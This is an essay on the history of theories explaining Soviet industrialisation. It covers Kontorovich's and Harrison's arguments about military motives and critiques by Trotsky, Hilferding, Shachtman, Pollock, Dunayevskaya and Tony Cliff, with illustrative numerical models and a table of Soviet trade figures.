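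An invented economy shows why their idea made sense. It produces 100 machines a year, which never wear out. Each machine used to make other machines raises annual machine output by a fifth of a machine, and each one used to make boots raises annual boot output by 1,000 pairs. Cautious planners put 20 of every 100 new machines into machine-making, so machine output grows by 4 per cent a year. Ambitious planners put in 80, and it grows by 16 per cent. In the first year, the cautious planners add 80,000 pairs of boots to annual output and the ambitious ones only 20,000. But the ambitious planners' annual boot output overtakes the cautious planners' in the twenty-first year and then pulls far ahead.

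A government that eventually wants to produce many boots can invest for two decades in the same way as one that wants tanks. We therefore cannot determine which goal the Soviet government had from its priority on heavy industry in the 1930s alone.

Some historians went further and denied the military motive. Maurice Dobb wrote in 1966 that it was very far from true that military considerations were major motives for industrialisation. Naum Jasny wrote in 1961 that defence was not a problem when the drive began. Both accepted that defence became more important in later plans. Kontorovich objects that neither gave reasons for dismissing what the Soviet leaders had said.

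### Kontorovich's case for military might

Kontorovich first objects to the idea that the Soviet rulers pursued growth for its own sake. Economists normally treat output as a means to something else, such as a better life or a stronger army. Industrialisation made life much worse, so if the rulers had no military aim, they must have wanted steel and electricity for their own sake. Kontorovich and Wein (2009) argue in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?* that this would have been irrational, and that the pursuit of military power better explains the main features of the Soviet economy.

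The dates are also evidence against the usual view that the strategy came from economists. The party called for faster growth in producer goods at its congress in December 1925 and at a conference in October 1926, and more emphatically in December 1927. Feldman did not publish his model until November 1928. Preobrazhensky's main work on the priority of heavy industry appeared in 1927, which Kontorovich thinks was probably too late to influence policy. Preobrazhensky also wanted to maximise long-run consumption, and he criticised the first plan for investing too much. Stalin had little regard for economists. He shut down their debate, imprisoned some of them and kept raising the plan's targets after the party had adopted it.

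This rules out Feldman as the plan's author and makes Preobrazhensky doubtful. Stalin could still have wanted growth without reading either of them, and growth could have had a purpose other than supplying the army. Krzhizhanovsky wanted the Soviet Union to grow faster than any capitalist country had, which for a communist would have been both a triumph in itself and an advertisement for the revolution. But the later record supports Kontorovich. If planners were building machines in order to make more consumer goods one day, they should at some point have switched to making those goods. Instead, the share of producer goods, which in Soviet statistics included weapons, was still rising in 1986, when it was 75.3 per cent of industrial output.

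Kontorovich argues that Stalin did not need an economist's advice to build steelworks, because rulers who wanted armies had been building up such industries for centuries. Peter the Great concentrated on metals, uniforms, ships' timber and gunpowder. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's reformist rulers developed heavy industry before light industry, almost entirely for the army and navy. Between 1930 and 1936, Japan's output of producer goods rose by 83 per cent and that of consumer goods by only 33 per cent. In Germany under Hitler, consumption stagnated while investment and steel production rose rapidly. The economist Peter Temin thought the similar results in Germany and the Soviet Union suggested similar aims.

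The comparison with Germany and Japan in the 1930s is good evidence that the Soviet economy resembled one preparing for war. It is much weaker evidence for claim 3, because those two countries were preparing to conquer their neighbours. A government that wants military power may build the same steelworks whether it is afraid or ambitious. Early Meiji Japan, which faced Western powers that had forced it to open its ports, is closer to a case of competitive compulsion.

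Kontorovich's most interesting argument is that the party leaders met the official goal of building socialism by redefining it. In the 1920s Bolsheviks had expected socialism to abolish money and markets. When this proved too difficult, the leaders settled for state ownership, counted individual artisans as part of the socialist sector and announced in the later 1930s that they had succeeded. Private firms had produced less than a tenth of industrial output in 1927, and the police soon suppressed them. Stalin could not claim to have surpassed a foreign air force in the same way, because experts could count Soviet aircraft and compare them with other countries', and a war might test the claim.

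This explains why a military target would constrain planners more than a socialist one, much as a competitor's price constrains a firm more than its owner's good intentions do. Stalin may still have cared just as much about socialism. Collectivisation was a socialist goal, as Kontorovich concedes, and the party could not achieve it by changing a definition. Stalin pursued it even though enormous numbers of people and livestock died, and even though a government that expected war soon had good reason not to antagonise its peasants.

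### The threat before Hitler

Harrison says that no country was planning to attack the Soviet Union when the industrialisation drive began, and that Moscow knew it. The great powers had neither the popular support nor the means for a war. Germany was the only one friendly to the Soviet Union, mainly because the friendship suited both countries. But Poland and Finland were hostile neighbours, and British, French, American and Japanese troops had intervened in the civil war. In May 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and shoppers cleared the shelves in the war scare that followed.

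The historian Alexander Erlich concluded that defence could not explain the plan. He argued that either no war was close or the plan was a foolish way to prepare for one, since the upheaval would weaken the country in the meantime. This is a good objection to the idea that Stalin expected an attack in 1928 or 1929. It is less effective against the idea that the plan was part of a defence programme meant to take ten years or more, and Kontorovich replies that Stalin took the long view. Kontorovich also mocks historians who describe the first plan as preparation for war with Hitler, who was not yet in power.

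Competition can compel a state to arm even when no attack is imminent. Ash's owner came under pressure as soon as he had good reason to expect a rival to buy the machine. Governments have to look even further ahead, because an arms industry takes years to build, as do the steel, fuel and machine-tool industries it depends on. The Bolsheviks had already fought off one foreign intervention, so it was reasonable for them to prepare for another.

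An unreasonable fear can also make a government accumulate capital, but then competition from its rivals does not determine how much. Harrison finds that Stalin described enemies everywhere even in his private letters, and his police beat prisoners into confessions that confirmed what he already believed. A government can also invent a threat to win an argument at home, in which case the threat explains its speeches but not its investment. In the war scare of 1927, Soviet leaders sometimes exaggerated their alarm for effect, but their fear of an eventual war was probably sincere.

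### Weapons against two enemies

Harrison thinks the war scare mattered mostly because of what Soviet leaders learned from it about their own people. Early in 1927 Mikhail Kalinin, the head of state, warned the Politburo that many peasants would not defend the Soviet government with any enthusiasm. Police reports that summer quoted workers who said that if war came they would kill the communists or make a second revolution. Stalin remembered that defeat by Japan had set off the revolution of 1905 and defeat by Germany had led to those of 1917.

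In Harrison's model, a dictator who wants to stay in power faces foreign and domestic threats, and can use arms and repression against them. Arms work better against foreign enemies and repression against domestic ones, but each helps with both. A strong army discourages rebels who hope for foreign help, and a country without rebels is harder to invade. Each threat also makes the other worse. The important difference between arms and repression is speed, because a dictator can have people arrested within weeks but needs years to build an arms industry.

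Suppose repression is half as effective as arms against invasion, and arms are half as effective as repression against revolt. A dictator with 6 units of arms and 4 of repression has 8 units of protection against invasion (6 plus half of 4) and 7 against revolt (4 plus half of 6). Assume this is just enough to meet both threats. The foreign threat then rises from 8 to 11, which encourages his opponents at home and raises the domestic threat from 7 to 8.5. With time to prepare, he can meet both threats by increasing his arms to 9 and leaving repression at 4.

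If the threat takes him by surprise, he still has only 6 units of arms. Raising repression to 5.5 would stop a revolt, but he has to raise it to 10 to make up for the missing arms and prevent an invasion. Harrison uses this to explain the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, when the police arrested 1.6 million people for political crimes and shot nearly half of them, although Stalin faced no serious opposition. Harrison argues that Stalin, unable to rearm fast enough to feel safe, was killing people who might side with an invader.

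The model fits the rise in arms production after 1935 and the fall in repression after 1938, but it is hard to test because we have to judge how threatened Stalin felt partly from what he did. Harrison looks for other rulers who killed potential traitors when a foreign threat suddenly grew. He finds some in Nazi Germany, Mao's China and ancient Sparta but admits that clear parallels to the Terror are rare.

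Even if Harrison is right, his model supports only part of claim 3. In the model, military spending depends on foreign rivals, and Harrison adds that a modern arms industry needs a whole industrial economy behind it. But the model also lets the dictator choose how to respond. Stalin could arm, terrorise his own population, and negotiate, as he did at the Geneva disarmament conference while secretly increasing his military budget. A threatened state therefore has several options that require very different amounts of investment, whereas no substitute for the machine would have kept Birch's owner in business for long.

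### Fear, ambition and the hold on power

The evidence we have does not let us distinguish between Stalin's most likely motives, which include fear of attack and ambition. He talked constantly about the danger of attack, and later events justified his fear. Harrison reports that most qualified Western scholars reject the theory that Stalin built up his army to conquer western Europe, because the archives do not support it. Kontorovich suggests that Soviet leaders may have been arming for lesser ambitions, such as helping revolutions abroad or making their country a greater power. He thinks that Western economists played down these ambitions by describing every Soviet weapon as defensive.

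The third motive is to stay in power at home. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron thought the regime invested so heavily to keep consumption low, because prosperous citizens would be harder to rule. Harrison notes that army leaders were already demanding rapid industrialisation in the mid-1920s, and that Stalin may have adopted their programme to win their loyalty while he was defeating his rivals in the party.

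A tractor factory would have served all three purposes. The Stalingrad works, for example, made tractors, but its designers planned it so that it could switch quickly to tanks. They were clearly thinking about war, but we cannot infer from this whether Stalin would have built a smaller factory, or none, if he had had nothing to fear.

The quarrel of 1928 is the best evidence of how much freedom Stalin had. Bukharin and Rykov faced the same foreign powers as Stalin and also wanted to industrialise. Rykov had told the congress that people would have to accept temporary shortages so that the country could build up heavy industry. But both men wanted a slower pace and an understanding with the peasants. Stalin got his way because he controlled the party, and the danger from abroad had not changed to a comparable degree. This counts against claim 3 but is consistent with the weaker version, in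 which rivalry only rules out very low rates of accumulation.

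## Rival accounts of the Soviet system, 1918 to 1950

Stalin's critics on the left had to explain why a state that owned nearly all industry drove its workers as hard as a private employer would, and why it put so much of what they produced into steelworks. Some thought pressure from foreign powers left the rulers little choice. Others traced the cause to managers' power over workers inside the factory. A few concluded that no economic force compelled the rulers.

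### Warnings from inside the party

The Left Communists were a Bolshevik faction that formed early in 1918 to oppose peace with Germany. After losing the vote on the peace at the party congress in March, by 28 to 12, they turned to economic policy. *Theses on the Current Situation* (1918), published in their journal *Kommunist*, predicted how an isolated Soviet state might slide into state capitalism. The government would seek agreements with Russian and foreign capitalists, who would end up running large trusts. The *Theses* predicted that piece rates, a longer working day and stricter discipline would naturally accompany this way of running industry. Commissars sent from the centre would take power from the local soviets, the elected councils in whose name the party ruled.

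Nikolai Ossinsky, a member of the faction, had been the first head of the council that ran Soviet industry. Ossinsky (1918), in *N. Ossinsky’s Critique of State Capitalism in Russia*, argued that state ownership alone would not prevent the slide, since the Prussian state owned its railways and nobody considered that a step towards socialism. He was attacking a plan under which the state would own the trusts but give the former owners interest-bearing bonds. The former owners would also help run the factories, and foreign bankers would be among the creditors.

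Ossinsky's main concern was that workers subjected to managers' unlimited authority and piece rates would become passive and never learn to run industry, and that the capitalists could then take it back. A worker can think of a factory as a place where people make useful things together, but a capitalist's manager has to get as much labour as possible out of the people he hires, and for that he needs unlimited authority over them. Piece rates help him because they make each worker a small trader in his own labour, competing with the others.

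In this account, the pressure comes from abroad, through the peace and the search for loans, but the damage occurs in the workplace. The Left Communists wanted revolution in other countries and factories run by workers and technicians under elected local councils.

The Left Communists were right about the workplace. Managers gained sole authority over their plants, and most workers were on piece rates by 1932. But the Left Communists had expected capitalists to bring this about, and the capitalists never got the factories. On 14 April 1918, six days before the theses appeared, the government rejected the steel magnate Meshchersky's proposal for a joint trust and chose full nationalisation instead. Factory discipline therefore came without the old owners, which left unexplained who needed it.

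### The state as employer

The council communists, most of them German or Dutch, argued that the state had become the capitalist. They wanted elected workers' councils to run production directly, without a party or state above them. Rudolf Sprenger, in theses on Bolshevism written in the early years of Hitler's rule, found capitalism in the everyday running of Soviet industry. Factories made goods for sale, and managers calculated profitability and tied wages to faster work. He wrote that no individual owned the surplus value workers produced, but that officials as a group lived off part of it and used the rest to expand industry, support the peasants and pay foreign debts.

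Sprenger did not think that foreign armies forced this on the government. He argued that Soviet leaders badly wanted to avoid war, partly because peasants with rifles might turn on them, and that they kept announcing an imminent invasion to justify harder work and military discipline in the factories. Kalinin's warning about the peasants in 1927 suggests that Sprenger understood what Soviet leaders feared. But the Politburo hid much of its military spending in the early 1930s, and a government that only wanted an excuse to press its workers would have had no reason to arm in secret. Sprenger was also badly wrong to count the peasants among those who gained, since millions had recently starved.

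The Dutch astronomer Anton Pannekoek came closer to Bukharin. In *State Capitalism and Dictatorship*, Pannekoek (1936) explained that officials could take over Russian industry because the revolution had destroyed a weak capitalist class, whereas in Germany the big industrialists still owned their firms and dominated the government. He noticed that states had taken the most power in Germany, Italy and Japan, which had few or no colonies and were preparing for war, and wrote that the struggle between capitalists continued as a struggle between nations. This is Bukharin's argument, but Pannekoek used it to explain the private economies, not Soviet planning.

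Mattick (1941) also derived the totalitarian economies from capitalist competition. He recognised the awkward fact that the most complete example had appeared in Russia and not in one of the oldest capitalist countries.

The council communists had good evidence that Soviet workers did not control what they made, but had much less to say about why officials invested so much of it. Officials who lived off the workers could just as well have spent that output on luxuries for themselves.

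### Trotsky and the cheap goods

Leon Trotsky led the Red Army in the civil war, and Stalin expelled him from the country in 1929. In *The Revolution Betrayed*, finished in 1936, Trotsky described factory life as bleakly as Sprenger had. He wrote that workers had lost all influence over management and that police repression reached into every plant. Yet he thought the Soviet Union was still a workers' state, though a degenerated one, because the property forms created by the revolution survived. Land, industry and transport were still nationalised, and the state still had a monopoly of foreign trade. In his view, the bureaucracy had taken political power from the workers but had not changed who owned the economy.

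Trotsky compared a citizen's income to a dividend plus a wage. If the people really owned the economy, everyone would draw the same dividend and only wages would differ. In one of his illustrations, a specialist gets ten times an unskilled worker's dividend and 15 times the wage. In his view, a privileged minority was therefore living partly on what others produced. He considered this theft by the people in charge of the property, but denied that it made them a capitalist class, because Soviet officials held no stocks or bonds, could not leave their posts to their children, and had to conceal how much they took.

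Trotsky disliked the term "state capitalism" and remarked that its advantage was that nobody knew exactly what it meant. He could imagine true state capitalism, in which all the capitalists of a country pooled their property in one company and the state ran it for them. Each would receive profit in proportion to his capital, through state bookkeeping instead of competition. But he thought that the owners would never agree to it, and that such a concentration of property would be too tempting a target for revolution. Mussolini and Hitler instead left industry to its owners and had the state bear the risks.

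Trotsky thought the main pressure on the Soviet Union came from outside. In the same book, he called military intervention a danger but thought that an "intervention of cheap goods in the baggage trains of a capitalist army" would be far worse, because Soviet productivity was so much lower. An American quarry worker produced 5,000 tons a year and a Soviet one 500. The best Soviet metal foundry produced a third as much per worker as the average American one.

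Suppose a pair of boots takes five hours to make in a Soviet factory and one hour in a foreign one. As long as the state controls imports, Soviet customers have to buy Soviet boots, and planners can spend the proceeds on steelworks. If foreign boots come in freely, the Soviet factory loses its customers and the planners lose its income. An army that can fight off an invader can't prevent this loss, because Soviet customers would want the foreign boots.

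The trade monopoly therefore kept competition out but did not close the gap that made competition dangerous. Trotsky thought planned growth would let the country arm and hold out, but that only a workers' victory in an advanced country could end the danger. Trotsky (1933) had already argued that a revolution that failed to spread abroad would have to contract along a "bureaucratic spiral" at home.

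This gives planners a reason to raise productivity, but it does not determine how fast they must do so. While the state's monopoly on foreign trade holds, a Soviet boot factory can be inefficient for decades and still sell its boots. The productivity gap puts pressure on planners only if they expect the monopoly to break down, and in the 1930s war was the most likely cause of that.

Trotsky's evidence of military pressure is more direct. He observed that Soviet goods were generally worse the closer they were to the ordinary consumer, and that the war industries had achieved the most because the army was the most powerful and demanding customer. We would expect this if quality improves where a foreign rival may one day test it. Trotsky also described how Hitler's rearmament changed the Red Army. Regular divisions replaced part-time territorial ones, whose share of the army fell from 74 to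 23 per cent, and the army grew from 562,000 to 1.3 million men.

He dated the increase to 1935, using the figures public at the time. Harrison's figures from the archives show that the army had already grown by more than half between 1931 and 1933. Much of the increase therefore came too early to be a response to German rearmament. Trotsky himself suspected that the Kremlin had a domestic motive for abolishing most of the militia, because it thought the militia's soldiers lived too close to the discontented population.

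Trotsky's forecasts are the best argument for his theory. He expected officials to want property they could leave to their children, since "it is not enough to be the director of a trust". If the regime fell and no socialist government replaced it, he predicted a return to capitalism and a catastrophic decline of industry. Russia in the 1990s fits both predictions well.

The word "workers" is harder to defend in Trotsky's theory that the Soviet Union was a workers' state. After 1945 the Soviet army and local communist parties set up copies of the Soviet economy across Eastern Europe. Barker points out in *Theories of Russia* that they did so without any workers' revolution. If state ownership is enough to make a workers' state, an occupying army can create one by decree. Requiring the workers to rule as well would exclude the Soviet Union, where by Trotsky's own description they no longer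 did. *What was the USSR?* (Aufheben, 1997) still describes his theory as the standard critical analysis of the Soviet Union since the 1930s, at least in Britain.

### Hilferding: an economy without its own laws

In *State Capitalism or Totalitarian State Economy*, Hilferding (1940) thought it pointless to argue over whether the Soviet economy was capitalist or socialist, because it was neither. Hilferding, from whom Bukharin had taken the idea of finance capital, wrote the article for a Russian exile journal in Paris. Liebich (1987) reads it as an early theory of totalitarianism, in which the Soviet Union is the first example of a new type of society.

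Hilferding was answering R. L. Worrall, a British Trotskyist, and *state capitalist or totalitarian state economy* (2019) reprints both sides. Worrall had argued that Soviet officials did the same job as a capitalist class because they accumulated capital. Hilferding replied that every economy more advanced than food-gathering, including a socialist one, has to build up its means of production. In his view, a blast furnace is capital if its owner built it to make a profit on the market, but not if a planning commission built it to produce steel.

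Hilferding then looked at prices, which in a market economy regulate how many shoes producers make. Soviet planners fixed the price of shoes and also decided how many to make, so the price still affected who got the shoes but not how many were made. He concluded that Soviet prices and wages had become a way of sharing out goods that was simpler than giving each person an allotment.

He also did not think that the bureaucracy ruled. It included everyone from postal clerks to generals, and it had no means of making a decision together. Stalin gave it orders, and during the purges he had thousands of industrial managers shot, which is hard to imagine if they were the ruling class. A small circle around the dictator chose economic aims that they thought would preserve and strengthen their power.

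In Hilferding's account, the state escapes economic laws, and everyone else is worse off for it. The chronic shortages of the 1930s support him. Soviet consumers wanted far more clothes and shoes than they could get. Under the law of value, that demand would have moved investment from steel to textiles, but the planners wanted steel and kept the investment there.

World prices still affected Soviet foreign trade. The Soviet Union had to earn foreign currency to buy machines, and when grain prices collapsed in the Depression, it had to export more grain for each machine. This constraint weakened as imports fell. A more serious objection is that a ruler who can ignore prices may still have to respond to rivals. If Stalin's circle chose whatever would keep them in power, and the German army could remove them, then German military strength had some influence on what they chose. Hilferding said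 little about this objection, and Cliff later based his reply on it.

### A new ruling class

Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 and the Soviet invasions of Poland and Finland that followed made it urgent for Trotsky's followers to decide whether to defend the Soviet Union in war. According to Socialist Alliance's *‘State Capitalism’*, they came to hold three opposing theories of the Soviet system, with sharply different political conclusions. One was bureaucratic collectivism, the view that the Soviet Union was a new kind of class society, neither capitalist nor socialist.

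Bruno Rizzi, an Italian shoe salesman, published an early version at his own expense in Paris in 1939. He argued that Soviet officials jointly owned the means of production through the state, and that workers with only one possible employer were closer to slaves than to wage earners. Bukharin had said much the same about his imaginary world trust. Rizzi thought Germany, Italy and even Roosevelt's America were moving in the same direction.

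The American philosopher James Burnham took up the idea in his popular 1941 book *The Managerial Revolution*. He claimed that managers were replacing capitalists everywhere because only managers knew how to run modern industry. He predicted that three managerial superstates, based on the United States, Germany and Japan, would fight over the world, so competition would continue after private ownership ended. He also expected Germany to win the war and the Soviet Union to break apart, but Soviet troops captured Berlin in 1945.

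Max Shachtman, who led the American minority that broke with Trotsky in 1940, made the more careful case. He argued that when the state owns all industry, a group can own industry only by controlling the state. The bureaucracy controlled the Soviet state and the workers did not, so he considered the bureaucracy a ruling class. This answers Trotsky's point about stocks and inheritance well, since medieval bishops could not bequeath the Church's estates either, but they lived off the peasants who worked them.

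Trotsky had left himself open to this argument. In September 1939 he wrote that if the new war did not lead to workers' revolutions, Marxists might have to admit that the Soviet Union was the first of a new type of exploiting society. The war ended after his death, without a revolution in any advanced country.

Shachtman attributed the drive to produce to the bureaucracy's desire for wealth, privilege and power. The desire for wealth and privilege explains why officials exploited workers, but not why they invested heavily for decades in industries that supplied few comforts. The desire for power explains that investment better. But if this includes power over other countries, foreign rivalry is again part of the explanation, and Shachtman would have needed to say how much of the investment was due to it.

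### Pollock: power instead of profit

The economist Friedrich Pollock had studied Soviet planning in the 1920s and belonged to the Institute for Social Research, then in exile in New York. In 1941 he described a model he called state capitalism, though he used the term differently from Cliff. In this model, the state decides what to produce, how much to invest and what to charge. Private owners may remain, but they lose control of their capital if their interests conflict with the plan. Managers still try to run their plants efficiently and may keep some profit as an incentive, but the desire for power has replaced the profit motive as the force that directs the economy.

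Like the planners of Bukharin's isolated trust, the planners in this model could prevent a slump by storing surplus goods and correcting the next plan. Pollock concluded that such an economy no longer had economic problems in the old sense, only problems of administration. It could still run short of raw materials or skilled labour, and its rulers could still quarrel over the plan.

Friedrich Pollock thought that state capitalism could be democratic or totalitarian. In the democratic version, voters would direct an economy that markets no longer controlled. He expected a totalitarian government to hold living standards down even when it could afford to raise them, since people with leisure and education might start to think critically. Arms production would use up what people did not consume, so the rulers would have a motive to arm even if they feared no rival. Gerschenkron later explained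 Soviet investment in a similar way.

Germany's rapid return to full employment under Hitler was Pollock's best evidence that a state could overrule the market, but critics disputed his account of Germany. His colleague Franz Neumann called "state capitalism" a contradiction in terms and argued that large German firms were still pursuing profit, with the regime's help. By contrast, the American writer Dwight Macdonald argued in an article reprinted in *Neither Capitalism nor Socialism* that Germany had ceased to be capitalist, but that this was no reason to support the British and American governments in the war.

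Neumann's objection hardly applies to the Soviet Union, which had no large private firms. But Pollock's model, like Hilferding's, leaves out competition between states. A government that can abolish slumps at home may still have to match its neighbour's air force, and its choice of what to produce is then less free than it appears to its planners.

### James and Dunayevskaya: the worker and the machine

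C.L.R. James, a historian from Trinidad, and Raya Dunayevskaya, who had been Trotsky's Russian-language secretary, left Trotsky's movement with Shachtman but rejected his theory. In 1941 Dunayevskaya argued that it made no difference whether private persons or the state owned the means of production. In her view, the means of production were capital if somebody other than the workers monopolised them and used them to extract labour, as she argued was the case in the Soviet Union.

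One account of the Soviet system goes back to Marx's contrast between a craftsman, who uses his tools, and a factory hand, who has to keep up with a machine. In the factory, a manager sets the pace, times each operation and raises the quota when the fastest workers beat it. The extra output goes into more machinery, which another manager uses in the same way. Ossinsky described the capitalist factory in similar terms in 1918. In 1950 James, Dunayevskaya and the philosopher Grace Lee compared Soviet planning with American mass production and found the same division in both between those who planned the work and those who did it.

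Theorists of state capitalism could cite many Soviet practices in support of their view. From 1935 managers used the records of the coal miner Alexei Stakhanov and his imitators to raise everyone's quotas, and a decree of June 1940 made it a crime to leave a job without permission. In 1943 a Soviet journal published an article saying that the law of value operated under socialism, although Soviet economists had taught the opposite for years. Dunayevskaya translated the article for American economists and treated it as an admission that the country was capitalist.

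The admission proves less than she thought. Soviet economists may have wanted a respectable Marxist reason for unequal wages and cost accounting, and giving these practices an old name does not show that competition regulated them. The decree of 1940 shows how little power workers had, but workers who cannot legally leave look more like Rizzi's slaves than like people selling their labour on a market.

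Barker puts James and Dunayevskaya in the same school as Cliff, who thought that foreign competition made the Soviet Union capitalist. They regarded the country as part of a capitalist world economy, but by their test a country could be capitalist without foreign competition. Marx had written that the centralisation of capital would reach its limit when one capitalist or one company owned all the capital in a society, and Dunayevskaya took this to mean that capitalism could survive complete state ownership. Bukharin had said that a world with a single trust would be "capitalism no more". By her reasoning such a world would still be capitalist, because the workers would have the same relation to the machines.

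Barker states the difficulty, although he does not direct it at them. He argues that capitalism needs both workers who do not control the means of production and competition between capitals, because capitalists have no motive to keep expanding without it. The planners of a world state could slow down every assembly line without being overtaken by a competitor. Dunayevskaya could answer that they would have no reason to do so for the workers' sake, which is probably true. But that answer concerns what rulers would choose to do, and she would still have to explain why they would go on accumulating.

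## Tony Cliff's argument that arms competition ruled the Soviet plan, 1948 to 1964

Tony Cliff thought Soviet officials kept accumulating because they had to keep up with foreign armies. Cliff, whose real name was Ygael Gluckstein, came to Britain from Palestine in 1946 as a follower of Trotsky. He recalls in *Trotskyism after Trotsky* that the new communist states of Eastern Europe made him doubt Trotsky's theory of the workers' state. He set out his own theory in a 142-page duplicated document in 1948, and revised it as a book in 1955 and 1964.

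Callinicos, a political theorist from Cliff's party, considers Cliff's theory much more developed than earlier theories of state capitalism, such as that of C.L.R. James. Its starting point is unexpected, because Cliff agreed with Hilferding that market forces did not regulate production inside the Soviet Union, but he thought Hilferding had ended his analysis too soon.

### One big factory

In *The Nature of Stalinist Russia*, Cliff first examines the Soviet economy in isolation from the rest of the world. The state owned both the tractor factory and the steelworks that supplied it, and decided through its plan what each would make. Cliff concludes that they were two workshops in one enterprise, even though the factory paid the steelworks for its steel. He compares them to the divisions of Ford, which might keep separate accounts but would still take orders from one management.

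Hilferding had seen Soviet prices mainly as a way of sharing out goods. Cliff, who called price "not the motor, but the transmission belt", added that planners used prices to keep track of costs. He imagined a Pharaoh dividing his slaves between growing food, irrigating the land and building pyramids. The Pharaoh could simply count slaves, but a Soviet planner also had to compare many kinds of machines, fuel and materials, and needed a common unit to do it.

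Labour was harder to fit into this picture, because Soviet workers earned wages and spent them in shops. Marx had said that labour power, the capacity to work, is a commodity only if workers have to sell it and are free to change employers. A Soviet worker could at most move between branches of the same employer, the state. Planners also fixed what total wages could buy by deciding how many consumer goods to make. If they planned a million pairs of boots at 50 roubles a pair and managers paid out a tenth more in wages than planned, the price might rise to 55 roubles, but workers would still get a million pairs.

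Cliff concluded that the law of value had no source inside the Soviet Union. He oversimplified, since managers hoarded materials and labour in defiance of the plan, as he later described at length. But their hoarding did not determine how much the country invested, which was what he wanted to explain.

### A firm among rivals

Cliff next asks why the planners divided the country's labour in one way rather than another. If the Soviet Union had no competitors, he says, the division would be "absolutely arbitrary". Since it did have competitors, its government was like a factory owner, who gives all the orders inside the factory but has to give orders that keep him in business.

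In Cliff's view, world competition determined *s/v*, *c/v*, and the ratio of producer goods to consumer goods in the Soviet economy. If foreign firms could sell freely in Soviet shops, for example, the government would have to get more output for each rouble of wages, which would raise *s/v*. It would also have to mechanise, which would raise *c/v*, and move labour out of consumer goods to build the machines.

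If foreign firms cannot sell in Soviet shops but a foreign army threatens the border, the government needs large quantities of steel, engines and explosives. It again has to hold down consumption, mechanise, and move labour into heavy industry. Cliff says the results would be "exactly the same" as if foreign firms could sell there.

The word "exactly" is too strong, because high costs put a producer at a disadvantage against commercial rivals, whereas a state falls behind military rivals when its weapons are too few or too poor. Cliff himself says in the later edition that a war economy has almost no limit on its market and no commercial need to cut costs. A planner short of labour still has a reason to cut them, since labour saved on one tank can go into another. Both kinds of rivalry can push up accumulation, but military rivalry puts much less pressure on the industries that armies do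 not need.

The word "arbitrary" is also too strong. Cliff accepts that real wages cannot stay below what workers need to survive, so even a state without rivals would have to produce a minimum of consumer goods. He means that above this minimum, no economic force would make the rulers choose one rate of accumulation over another.

### Tanks instead of sales

Cliff had to explain why the Soviet Union's competition with other countries was mainly military. His first reason was that the Soviet Union traded so little. The 1948 document gives these figures in millions of pre-war gold roubles, and the totals are sums of his two columns.

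| Year | Exports | Imports | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1913 | 1,520.1 | 1,375.0 | 2,895.1 |
| 1924/25 | 577.8 | 723.4 | 1,301.2 |
| 1927/28 | 791.6 | 945.5 | 1,737.1 |
| 1932 | 574.9 | 704.0 | 1,278.9 |
| 1937 | 377.2 | 294.2 | 671.4 |
| 1938 | 287.8 | 300.4 | 588.2 |

Trade fell by two thirds between 1927/28 and 1938, while industrial output multiplied. The trade figures are in gold roubles, but they fall almost in step with the current-price series in the 1964 edition, so they do not correct for the collapse of world prices. The 1964 series also includes 1930, when trade was 19 per cent higher than in 1928 because the government was exporting what it could to pay for foreign machines. Commercial pressure was therefore strongest at the start of industrialisation, when Cliff's theory treats it as secondary.

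His other reason was that neither side could compete for the other's customers. Soviet industry was too backward to flood foreign markets, and only an army could break the state's monopoly of foreign trade. Trotsky had worried most about the cheap goods that would follow such an army, while Cliff concentrated on the army itself.

Military competition changes what a competitor tries to produce. A capitalist who can make £100,000 on an investment of a million pounds does not care whether he makes shoes or cannon, because he wants to increase the value he owns and the product only has to be useful enough to sell. A government facing a hostile army needs particular use values, such as tanks and aircraft, and cannot replace them with shoes of equal value. Cliff says that the law of value here "expresses itself in its opposite", since competition makes the state aim at use values directly. The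 tanks are still a means of beating the state's rivals.

Cliff saw the same thing in the West. The arms manufacturer Krupp sold guns to the German state for a profit and would have sold butter just as willingly. The state needed guns, and it paid for them with taxes and loans from the whole economy. Cliff thought this purchase was an exchange only in form, and that it really served to spread the cost of arming across the country. This would have been obvious if the state had made the guns itself, as the Soviet state did.

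Cliff's argument answers the claim that the Soviet economy must have been moving toward socialism because it produced for use and not for profit. In his account, the planners produced what the army could use. But this makes his theory hard to refute. If production for profit and production for use by a state with enemies are both evidence of the law of value, it is difficult to say what a planned economy with armed neighbours would have to look like for the law not to apply.

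### A hundred units of labour

An invented example shows how a rival's arms could determine how much workers consume. A country has 100 units of labour a year and puts 20 of them into new machinery. A richer rival puts 10 units of its own labour into arms, and the country's rulers believe they have to match its output. Their factories are half as productive as the rival's, so they need 20 units to make the same weapons. This leaves 60 units for consumer goods, all of which go to the workers.

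The rival then improves its factories, so its 10 units of labour make 1.5 times as many weapons as before, and later twice as many. The country's own factories stay as they are.

| Productivity compared with the rival's | Arms | New machinery | Consumer goods | *s/v* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One half | 20 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| One third | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100% |
| One quarter | 40 | 20 | 40 | 150% |

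The surplus is the labour that goes into arms and machinery, so *s/v* rises from 40/60 to 60/40. Workers get a third fewer goods, although their rulers are no greedier and the rival puts no larger a share of its labour into arms.

The rulers could avoid this by investing earlier. Suppose they put 30 units a year into machinery from the start, which keeps the country at half the rival's productivity. Consumer goods immediately fall to 50 units. But arms never take more than 20, and by the time the rival's productivity has doubled, so has the country's. Its 50 units now make as many consumer goods as 100 did at the beginning. An arms race can therefore give a government a reason to build power stations and machine-tool works as well as tanks.

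The Soviet Union in the 1930s was closer to this second case, because it was catching up. In *Stalinist Russia*, Cliff puts output per industrial worker in 1913 at 25 per cent of the American level. He estimates that it reached about 30 per cent by 1937, while the State Planning Commission put it at 40.5 per cent.

The rulers in the example still have decisions to make, although Cliff says world capitalism "dictated" the Soviet ratios. If they think they can deter an attack with half as many weapons as their rival, they need only 20 units for arms in the last row and can leave the workers 60. After providing for arms, they have to divide the rest between machinery and boots. They can also find more labour. By Cliff's figures, the number of people working in Soviet manufacturing and mining rose from 3 million in 1928 to 8 million in 1932, and most of the new workers came from the villages.

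### How the pressure reached the factory

In the 1955 edition, Cliff explained why the rulers could not keep taking more from consumption. Hungry, badly housed and uneducated workers cannot run modern machinery. He compared the bureaucracy to a peasant who asks how much he must feed his horses to get more work out of them. In the invented example, cutting consumer goods from 60 units to 40 might make the remaining labour less productive, and the country would fall further behind. But workers who are better fed and educated also become more confident and less willing to put up with a dictatorship.

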